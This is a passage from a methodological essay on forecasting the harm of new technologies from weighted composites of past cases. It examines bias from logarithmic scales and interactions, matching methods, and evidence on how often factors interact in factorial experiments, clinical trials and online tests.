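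If σ is 1, so that luck typically multiplies or divides an outcome by about 2.7, a composite of three equally weighted donors gives a forecast 28 per cent too low, and a composite of five gives one 33 per cent too low. If σ is 2, the forecast from three donors is 74 per cent too low. Adding donors increases this bias, even though it usually reduces noise.

Curth and colleagues note that a forecaster could multiply by a correction factor, but this requires a perfect match, a chance term that is normally distributed on the log scale, and a good estimate of σ. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold in many applications. Half a dozen past technologies would give a poor estimate of σ.

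Averaging the survival times directly has the opposite bias under the same model. The relation between attributes and time curves upwards, so a perfectly matched composite of ordinary times is too high on average. A forecaster could use the two versions as a rough range if the composite matches the target. But in the example of harm per use and number of holders, both versions give 10 million, which is far from the true value.

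Curth and colleagues also tested the methods on records of 2,091 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy. They repeatedly drew a group with better than average prospects and used the remaining patients as donors. Since no one had been treated, a good method should have found no difference in survival between the groups. When the closest matches were removed from the donors, ordinary composites tended to overestimate survival and logarithmic ones to underestimate it. The logarithmic version did substantially worse overall. Curth and colleagues suggest that chance variation may have been large, that survival times may not have followed the assumed model, or that underestimation added to a bias already present in the sample. So the advantage that theory predicts for logarithms did not appear in these data, though this is only one dataset.

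*Synthetic Survival Control* (2025) averages hazards instead. A hazard is the chance that an event happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened already. The paper uses this method to study new treatments for T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, by building a synthetic United States from countries that still relied on older treatment. In held-back data, the synthetic version reproduced the main survival trends among American patients on the older treatment. A forecaster could average hazards in the same way for the time until governments regulate a technology, but would have no held-back data on a new technology to check the result.

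### Which scale to use for total harm

When a decision depends on how many people are affected, the forecaster should compare numbers of people rather than ratios. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of 100 doses of a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 per cent in one group of patients and from 4 to 9 per cent in another. The ratio is higher in the first group, at 2.5 against 2.25, but the doses would cure three extra people if they all went to the first group and five extra if they all went to the second.

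Total harm from a technology works the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a technology will kill 10,000 people or 1 billion. The expected number of deaths is about 500 million, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 3 million. A government that used the lower figure to decide how much to spend on prevention would badly underestimate the expected toll.

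Logarithms may still be useful at an earlier stage, when the forecaster averages past harms. These harms differ by many orders of magnitude, so an ordinary average mostly reflects the largest donor. If a donor with 10 million deaths has a weight of 0.1 and one with 100 deaths has a weight of 0.9, the ordinary average is about 1 million and the geometric average about 300. Slightly changing the weight on the larger donor would shift the ordinary average a lot. A forecaster can reasonably estimate effects on the scale where they are closest to additive, then convert the forecast into deaths, allowing for the spread of outcomes and the limit on total harm.

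Some decisions depend on whether harm will pass a threshold, such as a million deaths. The probability of passing it is the same whether the forecaster counts deaths or takes logarithms. But a composite still varies less than a real case, which matters most for extreme outcomes. If σ is 1, a real case has about a 1 in 100 chance of an outcome more than ten times the typical one. Treating a composite of three equally weighted donors as a real case would put that chance at about 1 in 30,000.

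The donors' records rarely show which scale is right. A similar problem affects difference-in-differences, which assumes that two groups would have changed by the same amount without a policy. Roth and Sant'Anna, in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), prove that this assumption holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only if the population divides into two parts, one where chance decides who is subject to the policy and one where the distribution of outcomes stays the same over time. Analysts have to justify their choice of scale unless they can defend those conditions.

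A technology forecaster has to make the same choice with less evidence. An additive regression fits the destructive donor, the easily copied donor and the harmless donor perfectly, whether the outcome is deaths or the logarithm of deaths. The forecast for the new technology is about 20 million deaths on the raw scale and 1 trillion on the logarithmic scale.

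## Matching methods that take interactions into account

When two attributes interact, a forecaster can match the target on their combination as well as on each attribute separately. Several statistical methods do this, and each can remove interpolation bias if the donor pool contains the right cases. But these methods need more donors than a technology forecaster usually has, and none can correctly forecast a technology that combines two extremes if no donor combines them.

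### Matching the product of two attributes

Suppose the donor pool has one technology for each combination of the lowest and highest values on the two scales, and outcomes follow the invented formula for total harm, 10a + 10b + 20ab.

| | Destructive ceiling (a) | Ease of copying (b) | Product (ab) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destructive only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
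| Easy to copy only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 |

As before, an equal mixture of the two middle donors forecasts 10 and an equal mixture of the first and last forecasts 20, although both match the target's attributes. Let w be the weight on the donor with both attributes. To match the target, the donor with neither must also have weight w, and the other two must each have weight 0.5 − w. The forecast is then 10 + 20w, which can range from 10 to 20, and the two attributes alone are no basis for choosing w.

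According to *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026), the best weights are not unique whenever the forecaster can move weight between donors without changing the average of any attribute. The forecast then becomes sensitive to noise and modelling choices. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* compared three common software implementations of synthetic control in eight simulated scenarios, and their estimates differed substantially, especially when the target did not fully overlap with the donors.

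The forecaster can determine the weights by also matching on the product ab as a third attribute. The target's product is 0.25. The composite's average product is w, because only the last donor has a product above zero. So w must be 0.25, all four donors get equal weight, and the forecast is 15, which is correct. This works because the outcome is linear in a, b and ab, although not in a and b alone.

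Adding the product also reveals an error that matching on the two attributes alone would miss. If the pool contains only the two middle donors, their composite matches the target on a and b but has an average product of 0 instead of 0.25. Multiplying this gap by the interaction coefficient of 20 gives 5, which equals the interpolation bias. A forecaster who doesn't know the coefficient can't calculate the bias but can still see the gap.

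Matching the product assumes that no other term is missing. Suppose harm were 10a² + 10b² + 20ab instead. The four donors would have the same outcomes as before, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so a forecaster could not detect the change from their records. The target's true outcome would be 10, but equal weights would still forecast 15. The mixture of the two middle donors, which ignores the interaction, would happen to be right. The forecaster could not match the squares as well with these donors, because the average of a² across them always equals the average of a. That would require donors with intermediate scores.

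### Balancing many functions at once

Attributes can also combine in ways that products don't capture. Hazlett (2016), in *Kernel Balancing*, simulated studies of whether peacekeeping missions after civil wars make peace last longer. Each of 500 simulated datasets had 500 cases, described by the length of the war, the number of deaths, the level of democracy and the number of factions. Missions tended to go to the most intense wars, measured by deaths divided by the length of the war. Peace also lasted longer after intense wars, but the missions had no effect on it, so a sound method should find an effect of zero.

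Matching on the four attributes left a considerable difference in intensity between wars with and without missions. When Hazlett also matched on the attributes' squares and all their pairwise products, which few researchers do in practice, the difference grew. Weights that equalised the averages of the four attributes reduced the difference only modestly. All three approaches gave badly biased estimates, although intensity depends entirely on two measured attributes.

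Hazlett's alternative, kernel balancing, doesn't require the researcher to list the combinations that matter. It uses a similarity score, called a kernel, that is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The method calculates each case's similarity to every case in the data, then chooses non-negative weights for the donors so that their weighted average similarities equal the target group's averages. Any outcome that is a weighted sum of these similarities will then have the same average in both groups. Such sums can approximate most smooth surfaces by adding up enough overlapping hills, each centred on an observed case. In the simulation, the estimates were almost unbiased.

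On the four-donor table, kernel balancing can find the right answer without the product being specified. The target is equally similar to all four donors, so the closest achievable match gives them equal weights, and the forecast is 15. *A Convexified Matching Approach to Imputation and Individualized Inference* (Hur and Liang, 2024) uses kernels in a method that combines matching with synthetic control. The method minimises the remaining gap in similarity and penalises uneven weights, so it still produces weights when an exact match is impossible. It would also weight the four donors equally.

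Kernel balancing depends on the assumption that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the similarities. Hazlett notes that such sums can reproduce any continuous function as the number of cases grows without limit, but half a dozen past technologies provide only half a dozen terms. If harm followed the formula with squares, kernel balancing would choose the same equal weights and again forecast 15 instead of 10. The forecaster also has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it falls very fast, no donor resembles the target, and if it falls very slowly, the method mostly matches the averages of the attributes, as ordinary synthetic control does.

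### Using only close donors

A forecaster can limit the error from interactions by restricting the composite to donors that individually resemble the target, instead of matching more functions. With the formula 10a + 10b + 20ab, a composite that matches both attributes has an error 20 times the size of the weighted covariance. The size of the covariance is at most half the sum of the two variances, and that sum is the donors' average squared distance from the target. So the error is at most 10 times the average squared distance. For the corner donors, the squared distance is 0.5 and the limit is 5, which is the actual error of either half-and-half mixture. For the closer donors at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the limit and the actual error are both 0.2.

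Nearest-neighbour matching averages the outcomes of the few donors closest to the target, with equal weights. It assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the attributes, but not that it changes linearly. With a single donor there is no interpolation bias, however strongly the attributes interact, and the whole error comes from the distance to that donor, which can make it large. If the target scores 0.6 on both attributes, its true outcome is 19.2, but the nearest corner donor has both attributes and an outcome of 40. If the target scores 0.4 on both, its true outcome is 11.2, but the nearest donor's is 0. The method always returns an estimate, even when the nearest donor is far away.

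Exact matching on the joint category is stricter. The forecaster sorts each attribute into levels, such as low and high, and uses only donors with the same combination of levels as the target. This method requires no assumption about how attributes combine, but the forecast can depend on the cutoffs between levels. If 0.5 counts as high, the target in the table matches only the donor with both attributes, and the forecast is 40, but it drops to 0 if 0.5 counts as low. With three levels, the target falls in the middle on both attributes and has no match.

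The number of joint categories also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Six attributes with two levels each have 64 possible combinations. If the attributes are unrelated and both levels are equally common, the chance that at least one of twelve donors shares the target's combination is about 17 per cent.

*Caliper Synthetic Matching* measures distance from the target instead of using fixed categories. The analyst sets the largest acceptable difference on each attribute, keeps only the donors within those limits, and builds a synthetic control from them. The paper proves that the bias can't exceed the limit multiplied by the steepest rate at which the outcome changes. In the invented formula, the steepest rate is 60 points when both scores rise by 1, so a limit of 0.1 caps the bias at 6 points. Building a synthetic control within the limit removes the linear part of the bias. If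 no donor qualifies, the analyst widens the limit until it includes the nearest one and records its distance.

A distance limit doesn't help with the four-donor table. Every donor differs from the target by 0.5 on each attribute, so the limit admits either all four or none. If it admits them, the weights are as undetermined as before.

The paper tested the method on a simulated problem much like the one in technology forecasting. The 100 targets clustered around (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), while 450 donors clustered around the other two corners, (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). The outcome depended on an interaction. Distance-limited matching did well even against complex machine-learning methods, and methods that could not take the interaction into account were badly biased. But the simulation also included 100 donors spread evenly over the whole square, which gave the targets some close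 matches. The paper presents the simulation as an example of favourable conditions for the method.

Its results were less favourable on three standard simulated problems, with 4, 6 and 10 attributes. Matching fell further behind the more flexible statistical models as the number of attributes rose. These problems had few complicated interactions, so models that extrapolated the separate effect of each attribute tended to be right, and matching gained little from avoiding extrapolation.

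Close donors can be hard to find, as a test on real data shows. In Brazil, 54 schools applied for an education programme but were randomly assigned not to receive it. The paper compared them with more than 4,400 schools outside the trial. Neither group received the programme, so the correct estimate of its effect was zero. The method's estimate was 0.035, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 0.039. But 5 of the 54 schools had no comparison school within the limit, even with so many candidates and only four attributes to match, three of them earlier test scores. A forecaster with a dozen past technologies is likely to have much more trouble finding close matches.

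Using only a few close donors loses little precision, because most of the chance error in the forecast usually comes from the target itself. If chance affects the target and every donor equally and independently, the variance of the forecast error due to chance is 2 times that of a single case with one donor, 1.25 times with four equally weighted donors, and 1.08 times with twelve. If four or five good matches exist, adding less similar ones improves precision slightly and may introduce a large bias.

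### Averaging the nearest donors with a composite

A composite can fit the target well and still suffer from interpolation bias. Matching to the nearest donors avoids interpolation, but those donors may be too different from the target. Kellogg and colleagues take a weighted average of the two forecasts, φ times the nearest-neighbour forecast plus (1 − φ) times the synthetic control forecast. They choose φ and the number of nearest donors by testing different values on the target's own past.

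For a target at (0.6, 0.6), the true outcome is 19.2. One composite of the corner donors matches both attributes and forecasts 16, while the nearest donor has an outcome of 40. These errors have opposite signs, so a weighted average can cancel them. Putting a weight φ of about 0.13 on the nearest donor gives 19.2, but a φ of 0.5 gives 28, much worse than the composite alone. If both errors have the same sign, no average can be better than the more accurate of the two.

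Kellogg and colleagues tested their method on income per head in Spanish regions, using data originally collected to study the cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They ran a placebo test on 13 regions, treating each as if an event had struck it in 1970 and comparing the forecasts with its actual income from then on. They left out three other regions because synthetic control fitted their earlier incomes particularly badly.

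The methods matched the regions on 1960s averages of 13 characteristics, including income, education, investment, industry mix and population density. To choose φ, the team used data up to 1964 to forecast 1965, then data up to 1965 to forecast 1966, and so on until 1969. The table shows the average error for 1970 to 1997, in 1986 dollars per person. The last column shows what the error would have been if the team had chosen the settings with hindsight. The distance penalty, from Abadie and L'Hour, discourages putting weight on donors far from the target.

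| Method | Average error | Average error with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average of matching and synthetic control | $261 | $173 |
| Synthetic control | $289 | $289 |
| Synthetic control with a distance penalty | $300 | $258 |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | $496 | $302 |

The combined method was about 10 per cent more accurate than synthetic control, but both had large errors. Income per head in the Basque Country had grown by an average of $159 a year before 1970, so even the combined method's error exceeded a year and a half of growth. The combined method was more accurate in seven regions, less accurate in five and tied in one. Its largest gains came in regions such as Asturias, where synthetic control missed by $903 and the combined method by $787.

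Nearest-neighbour matching beat synthetic control in only five regions, and in Catalonia its error was $1,351, compared with $252 for synthetic control. Some of this may be due to how the team scaled the characteristics. Synthetic control used the importance weights from the original terrorism study, while nearest-neighbour matching scaled every characteristic by its spread, so the table doesn't cleanly compare the two methods. The team ran the version with a distance penalty both ways, and its average error was $300 with the importance weights and $526 with scaling by spread. The choice of weights changed the error far more than adding matching to synthetic control did.

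*Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Trade Off Biases from Extrapolation* (Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, matched regions on their incomes from 1955 to 1969 and measured errors only up to 1973. The average errors were $97 for the combined method, $125 for synthetic control and $157 for matching. The methods ranked in the same order in both versions, but the best single value of φ for all the regions fell from about 0.4 in this version to about 0.05 in the later one, so a forecaster could hardly borrow a value of φ from Spain and apply it to technologies.

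The earlier version also describes simulations in which four hidden causes drove regional incomes. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but its advantage came mainly from regions that no composite could fit well. When the team reduced the hidden causes to two, synthetic control was more accurate in every region that a composite could fit closely. Incomes were linear in the hidden causes in both simulations, so the team says synthetic control should have little interpolation bias. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about interactions, and the gains on the real data may also have sources other than interactions.

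New technologies lack the history needed to choose φ. A forecaster could instead treat each past technology as the target, forecast it from the others, and choose the φ that works best on average. A dozen past technologies would provide only a dozen tests, though, and the Spanish results suggest that the best φ varies widely from case to case.

### Counting conditions against donors

If a forecaster scores technologies on six attributes, matching every attribute and the product of every pair imposes 21 conditions, because six attributes form 15 pairs. With 12 donors, only 11 weights are free, because the weights must add up to one. In general, 11 free weights can't satisfy 21 conditions, even if negative weights are allowed. An exact match would usually take at least 22 donors. Matching the squares of the six attributes as well would raise the number of conditions to 27 and the minimum number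 of donors to 28.

Even 22 donors would rarely be enough, because the weights can't be negative. Wendel's theorem gives the chance that a target lies inside the convex hull of donors scattered symmetrically around it. That symmetry is a generous assumption for an unusual new technology. With twelve donors and six unrelated attributes, the chance is 50 per cent. If the 21 conditions behaved like 21 unrelated attributes, the forecaster would need 42 donors for the same chance, and with 22 donors the chance would be about 1 in 2 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because products of attributes are related to the attributes themselves. Kellogg and colleagues note that no region in the Spanish data lay inside the convex hull of the others.

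When an exact match is impossible, adding a product to the matching conditions can worsen the match on the attributes themselves. Suppose the four-donor table lacks the donor with neither attribute. The only composite that then matches the target on a and b is an equal mixture of the two middle donors. If the forecaster adds the product and gives all three conditions equal importance, the best weights are 5/12 on each middle donor and 1/6 on the donor with both attributes. This composite scores 0.58 on each attribute, compared with the target's 0.5, and its average product is 0.17, compared with the target's 0.25.

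| Donor with neither attribute missing | True outcome | Forecast, attributes only | Forecast, attributes and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of 20ab | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| No interaction | 10 | 10 | 11.7 |

With the interaction, matching the product corrects the forecast completely, but only because the remaining mismatches happen to cancel. Without it, matching the product creates an error of 1.7 that the simpler method would have avoided. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* likewise notes that matching on combinations of attributes guards against a bias that doesn't exist if the attributes are additive.

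A forecaster could add only the most important product, such as destructive ceiling times ease of copying. That makes seven conditions for 11 free weights, which is much more manageable. But the forecaster needs a reason to choose that product over the other 14, and Hazlett argues that background knowledge is very rarely enough to identify which functions of the attributes matter. Two products can be chosen in 105 ways, and each choice may give a different forecast. A forecaster who tries several could easily settle on the one that confirms a prior belief, so choosing the products before looking at the donors' outcomes is safer.

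### Targets that no donor resembles

For a target that scores 1 on both attributes, the full four-donor table gives the correct forecast of 40, because all the weight goes to the donor with the same scores. Nearest-neighbour matching also gives 40 with one donor, but with two it averages 40 and 10 and forecasts 25.

If we remove that donor from the table, three are left, with outcomes of 0, 10 and 10:

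| Method | Donors used | Forecast (true outcome 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching each attribute | The two middle donors, equally | 10 |
| Matching the product too | The two middle donors, equally | 10 |
| Kernel balancing, with similarity falling moderately with distance | The two middle donors, equally | 10 |
| Nearest neighbour | Either or both of the middle donors | 10 |
| Exact matching on the joint category | None | None |
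| Distance limit below 1 | None, unless the limit widens | None, or 10 |
| Average of matching and synthetic control | The middle donors | 10 |

Matching the product makes no difference because it is 0 for all three donors and therefore for every composite. The other methods can't do better, because their weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the forecast can't exceed the highest donor outcome, which is 10. Taking interactions into account can correct how a forecaster combines donors, but it can't provide the outcome of a combination of attributes that no donor has.

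An imperfect precedent, such as the earlier example at (0.8, 0.8), would help all the methods that produce a forecast. Having such a precedent matters more here than which of these methods the forecaster chooses.

The methods also differ in how clearly they reveal a problem to the forecaster. Exact matching and a strict distance limit return no forecast. Synthetic control returns 10, and only the gap of 0.5 on each attribute shows that something is wrong. With several targets, even that gap can disappear. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* gives an example with two targets at opposite corners and two donors at the other corners. If these are the corners of the four-donor table, both groups would average 0.5 on each attribute, so a check of the averages would show a perfect match, even though the average outcome would be 20 for the targets and 10 for the donors.

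## How often factors interact in controlled experiments

In the largest collection of controlled experiments discussed here, about one pair of factors in nine interacted, but the rate was one in three among pairs where each factor had an effect on its own. These rates matter because defenders of composite analogues can also reply that interactions are rare, so they will seldom make an average of past cases wrong. Controlled experiments are the best place to check this because an experimenter can create every combination of two factors and measure the results, which nobody can do with technologies.

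### Measuring an interaction

A factorial experiment tests combinations of the levels of two or more factors. Two factors that can each be low or high give four combinations. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it for field trials in 1926, and his colleague Frank Yates set out the calculations in the 1930s. Fisher argued that experiments that change one factor at a time give no information about interactions, because they never test two changes together.

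Yates defined a factor's main effect as the average of its effects at the two levels of the other factor, and the interaction as half the difference between those two effects. In the invented formula for total harm, 10a + 10b + 20ab, the four combinations have outcomes of 0, 10, 10 and 40. Raising the destructive ceiling adds 10 when copying is hard and 30 when it is easy, so its main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10.

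The number of possible interactions rises quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with two levels each have 64 combinations, 6 main effects, 15 interactions between two factors and 20 between three. Experimenters therefore often test only some of the combinations. One experiment that Walwyn and colleagues describe tested six changes to the feedback that hospitals receive from clinical audits. It involved 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff and used 32 of the 64 combinations. The analysts therefore could not separate each two-factor interaction from the interaction between the other four factors, so they had to assume that the four-factor interactions were negligible.

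The history of technology is like a factorial experiment with most of the combinations missing. If nuclear weapons and software are the only past cases, the forecaster has two of the four combinations of destructive ceiling (high or low) and copying (hard or easy). The higher ceiling always occurs with harder copying, so the forecaster can't separate their effects, let alone tell whether they interact.

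### A count from 113 data sets

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, reanalysed 113 data sets from 46 published experiments, some of which measured several outcomes. They classified an effect as active if it stood out statistically from the noise. Of the main effects, 41 per cent were active, compared with 11 per cent of interactions between two factors and 6.8 per cent of interactions between three. These rates come from the paper's table of results, though its text also uses 7.4 and 2.2 per cent. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median interaction between two factors.

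Statisticians who design experiments already expected a pattern like this, and *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* describes three of their rules of thumb. Effect sparsity means that only a fraction of the possible effects explain much of the variation in the outcome. Hierarchy means that an interaction is less likely to matter the more factors it involves. Heredity means that an interaction is worth considering only if both of its factors matter separately (the strong version) or at least one does (the weak version). These rules can fail, and the paper mentions high-order interactions among species that affect ecosystem diversity.

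The 11 per cent figure supports the reply that interactions are rare. Suppose that two attributes each have a main effect of 20 on harm and that their interaction is a quarter as large, or 5, in line with the ratio of the medians. A harmless technology that is hard to copy would score 0, a technology with either attribute would score 15, and one with both would score 40. An equal composite of the two middle cases would forecast 15 for the technology with both, which is 25 points too low. Without the interaction, the middle cases would score 20 each, and the forecast would still be 20 points too low. So an interaction of typical size adds only 5 points to the 20-point error caused by the lack of a donor with both attributes.

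A system can have several active interactions even when each possible interaction is unlikely to be active, because there are many more possible interactions than factors. At Li and colleagues' rates, a system with six factors would have on average about 2.5 active main effects, 1.7 active interactions between two factors and 1.4 between three. A forecaster who scores technologies on six attributes should therefore expect some interactions.

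### When both factors matter

A forecaster who worries about destructive ceiling and copying cost chose those attributes because each seems to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues found that 33 per cent of pairs of factors had an active interaction when both factors had active main effects, compared with 0.48 per cent when neither did.

The 33 per cent is therefore a better starting estimate than 11 per cent for a pair of attributes chosen for their importance. But two-thirds of such pairs had no interaction large enough to stand out, so without other information about a pair, a detectable interaction is still less likely than not.

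The 33 per cent estimate applies only to outcomes that both attributes affect. Total harm plausibly depends strongly on both. But if governments decide when to regulate based only on the destructive ceiling, copying cost has no main effect on the time until regulation, and the estimate doesn't apply to that outcome.

Main effects and interactions are linked partly by definition. A main effect is an average over the levels of the other factor, so an interaction can create one. Suppose a technology does 40 points of harm if it is both destructive and easy to copy, and none otherwise. Each attribute then has a main effect of 20, although neither does any harm without the other. A forecaster usually sees the effect of each attribute only when the other is low, as with nuclear weapons and ordinary software. Li and colleagues measured the average effect instead, so even the 33 per cent is only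 an approximate guide.

In the original units, 83 per cent of active interactions between two factors were synergistic, meaning that when both factors raised the outcome, raising them together added more than the sum of their separate effects. If that proportion also holds for pairs in which both factors matter, about 27 per cent of those pairs interact synergistically and about 6 per cent interact in the opposite direction. Synergistic interactions make a composite's underestimate of total harm worse.

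Taking logarithms removed most of this lopsidedness, as one would expect if many of the factors multiplied each other. But the logarithm simplified only 13 of 107 data sets, so most of them did not have interactions that a change of scale would remove. A forecaster comparing numbers of deaths should in any case use the figures for the original units.

### Experiments that cover a narrow range

Li and colleagues caution that experimenters often vary each factor only a little, which makes effects look additive. This happens because a small patch of a smooth curved surface is almost flat.

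The earlier example of potential deaths shows how large this problem can be. Potential deaths equal deaths per use times the number of holders, so the effect of each factor is proportional to the other. An experimenter who varied both factors only slightly would still find main effects much larger than the interaction.

| Range of each factor | Main effect divided by interaction |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent either side of the middle | 10 |
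| 25 per cent either side of the middle | 4 |
| From 10 to 1,000,000 | 1 |

The second row has the same ratio as the medians in Li and colleagues' data. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a ratio of four alone whether the factors interact weakly, or multiply each other in an experiment where the high level is only two-thirds above the low one.

Controlled experiments probably understate how much attributes such as destructive ceiling and copying cost would interact. Technologies differ in these attributes by many orders of magnitude, whereas engineers testing a manufacturing process have little reason to change a temperature by a factor of a thousand. The experiments could instead overstate the interaction if, over such a wide range, the outcome reaches a limit such as the size of the world's population.

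### Rare or just undetected

An effect that doesn't stand out from the noise may still exist. Suppose an experimenter divides N people equally among the four combinations of two factors, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ within each group. The main effect of one factor is the average outcome of the half who received it minus that of the half who did not, and its standard error is 2σ/√N. Yates's interaction compares people who received both factors or neither with people who received exactly one. This is also a difference between the averages of two halves, so it has the same standard error.

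An experiment can detect an interaction as easily as a main effect of the same size, but interactions are usually smaller. Detecting an effect a quarter as large with the same reliability takes 16 times as many people. If the standard deviation is 1 and the main effect is 0.2, about 780 people give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. An interaction of 0.05 requires about 12,500 people for the same chance. With 780, the chance of detecting it is about 11 per cent.

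Medical researchers often state the requirement as a rule that a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size. They measure an interaction as the full difference between a treatment's effects with and without the other treatment, instead of half the difference. This doubles both the interaction and its standard error, so the statistical test is the same. Walwyn and colleagues point out that the fourfold rule is not true of factorial trials in general.

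The number of patients a trial needs to detect an interaction depends on how large the interaction is relative to the main effect, as two invented cases show. If a drug adds 10 points to recovery alone and nothing when patients also take a second drug, its main effect is 5 and Yates's interaction is also 5 in size, so a trial can detect both equally well. If the second drug only reduces the benefit to 5 points, the main effect is 7.5 and the interaction is 2.5 in size. The trial then needs nine times as many patients to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect.

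Statisticians have disagreed about how often factors interact since factorial experiments became common. In 1935 Jerzy Neyman argued that interactions between two factors were "practically undetectable" in the experiments of the time. He constructed a case in which a real interaction was not statistically significant, although each factor's effect alone was quite different from its main effect. Yates replied that Neyman had exaggerated the problem, and that experimenters identify interactions over a series of experiments.

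Li and colleagues pooled 113 data sets, which is closer to what Yates had in mind than relying on any one experiment. But they still had to classify each interaction separately as active or not, so the 11 per cent depends on how many interactions were large enough to detect as well as how many existed. Chance could also have made some inactive interactions look active.

The undetected interactions are mostly small within the range the experimenters tested. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasts about technologies similar to past ones, but less so for technologies far outside that range. Under the product rule, an experimenter who varied each factor by 10 per cent could easily miss an interaction that would dominate the outcome once both rose a thousandfold.

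### Trials on people

A technology's spread, adoption and regulation depend on how people behave, so experiments on people may be a closer comparison for forecasters than experiments on physical processes. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. In 19 of them, the researchers used a model that ignores interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues added the interactions, more than half of the results from those 19 experiments were no longer statistically significant.

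This doesn't show that more than half of the treatments interacted. When an analyst adds the interaction, the estimate changes from the treatment's average effect to its effect when given alone, so it moves if the treatments interact. The estimate also becomes noisier, because the analyst can no longer pool people who received the other treatment with people who did not. In an experiment with two treatments, the standard error rises by about 41 per cent. Even if the estimate didn't change, a result 2.5 standard errors from zero would fall to about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

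The economists who used the short model assumed that the interactions were zero, and the reanalysis shows how much their conclusions depended on this. Many of the experiments were probably too small to check the assumption, so the number of significant interactions in them would be a poor guide to how many were real.

Medical researchers have often designed trials on the assumption that treatment effects are additive. Walwyn and colleagues describe two schools of thought about factorial trials. One began with Fisher and Yates and uses the trials to study interactions. The other goes back to the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who argued in 1978 that a trial could answer two questions with the number of patients needed for one if it tested two largely unrelated treatments on the same people. This works best when the treatments don't interact, so researchers who follow Peto tend to choose treatments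 that they expect to be additive.

The best-known trial of this type in the review, ISIS-2, gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither. The investigators reported that the effects on deaths from vascular causes appeared additive, which is evidence that two strong treatments can combine additively. But they chose treatments they expected not to interact, whereas critics of composite analogues single out destructive ceiling and copying cost because they expect those two to interact.

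A count of interactions across clinical trials would depend on why researchers ran each trial. An earlier team found 752 trials published up to March 2018 that randomised individual patients to combinations of two treatments. Reviews of such trials found that researchers poorly explained why they used the design. Walwyn and colleagues do not estimate how often treatments interact.

They do reanalyse one trial in which the interaction was larger than either main effect. Kingkaew and colleagues sent text messages to 1,571 people who smoked. Some messages aimed to increase people's capability to stop smoking, and others their opportunity. The simplified version below shows the share of people who reported a week without smoking one month later, among the 1,310 who provided data. The researchers also tested messages about motivation, but this version combines the groups with and without them.

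| Text messages | Not smoking |
|---|---|
| Neither type | 41% |
| Capability only | 43% |
| Opportunity only | 43% |
| Both types | 31% |

Each type of message had a main effect of about −5 percentage points, and neither effect was statistically significant. Their interaction was significant, at about −7 points. An analyst who applied even the weak heredity rule, which requires a significant main effect before looking for interactions, would have missed this interaction, the most important result.

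The same figures can test a composite. Suppose a forecaster had only the first three groups and wanted to predict the result of sending both types of message. Averaging the two middle groups equally gives 43 per cent, and an additive regression on all three groups gives 45 per cent. The true figure was 31 per cent. No weighted average of the three groups could have been lower than 41 per cent. If the messages had been additive, the composite would have been off by only about 2 points, so the interaction caused far more of the error here than the missing donor did.

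This unpublished trial does not show how common such results are, because Walwyn and Kingkaew, who worked on it, chose it to illustrate how different analyses treat an interaction. The small rises from 41 to 43 per cent could also be due to chance. But the trial does show that two changes that look harmless separately can do worse together than either did alone.

### Online tests

Technology companies run the most experiments on people. In a typical online test, a website randomly shows some users a new version of a feature and compares them with users who see the old one. Companies run so many of these tests that the same user is often in several at once, so analysts can look for interactions between thousands of pairs of changes.

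Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) reports a search for interactions in four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. The team took every pair of tests that ran on a single day and checked, for each measure of user behaviour, whether the effect of one test depended on which version of the other the user saw. This produced hundreds of thousands of comparisons. After correcting for that number, they found no interactions in three of the products, and in the fourth they found interactions in about 1 in 50,000 comparisons. None of these was a clear reversal in which a change helped one group of users and harmed the other.

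With 300,000 comparisons and a tolerance of 5 per cent for false discoveries, the correction requires a single real interaction to be more than five standard errors from zero to count, compared with about two in an ordinary experiment. Microsoft acknowledges that the method could miss a difference between an effect of 10 per cent and one of 11 per cent. However, the results as a whole looked almost exactly as they would if there were no interactions, and many moderate interactions would have disturbed that pattern. This pattern is good evidence that practically important interactions were rare in these products.

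Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024), in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, found a very different result at a large e-commerce company, where a large proportion of the tests that ran together had statistically significant interactions. Ignoring these interactions often made a change look more beneficial than it was.

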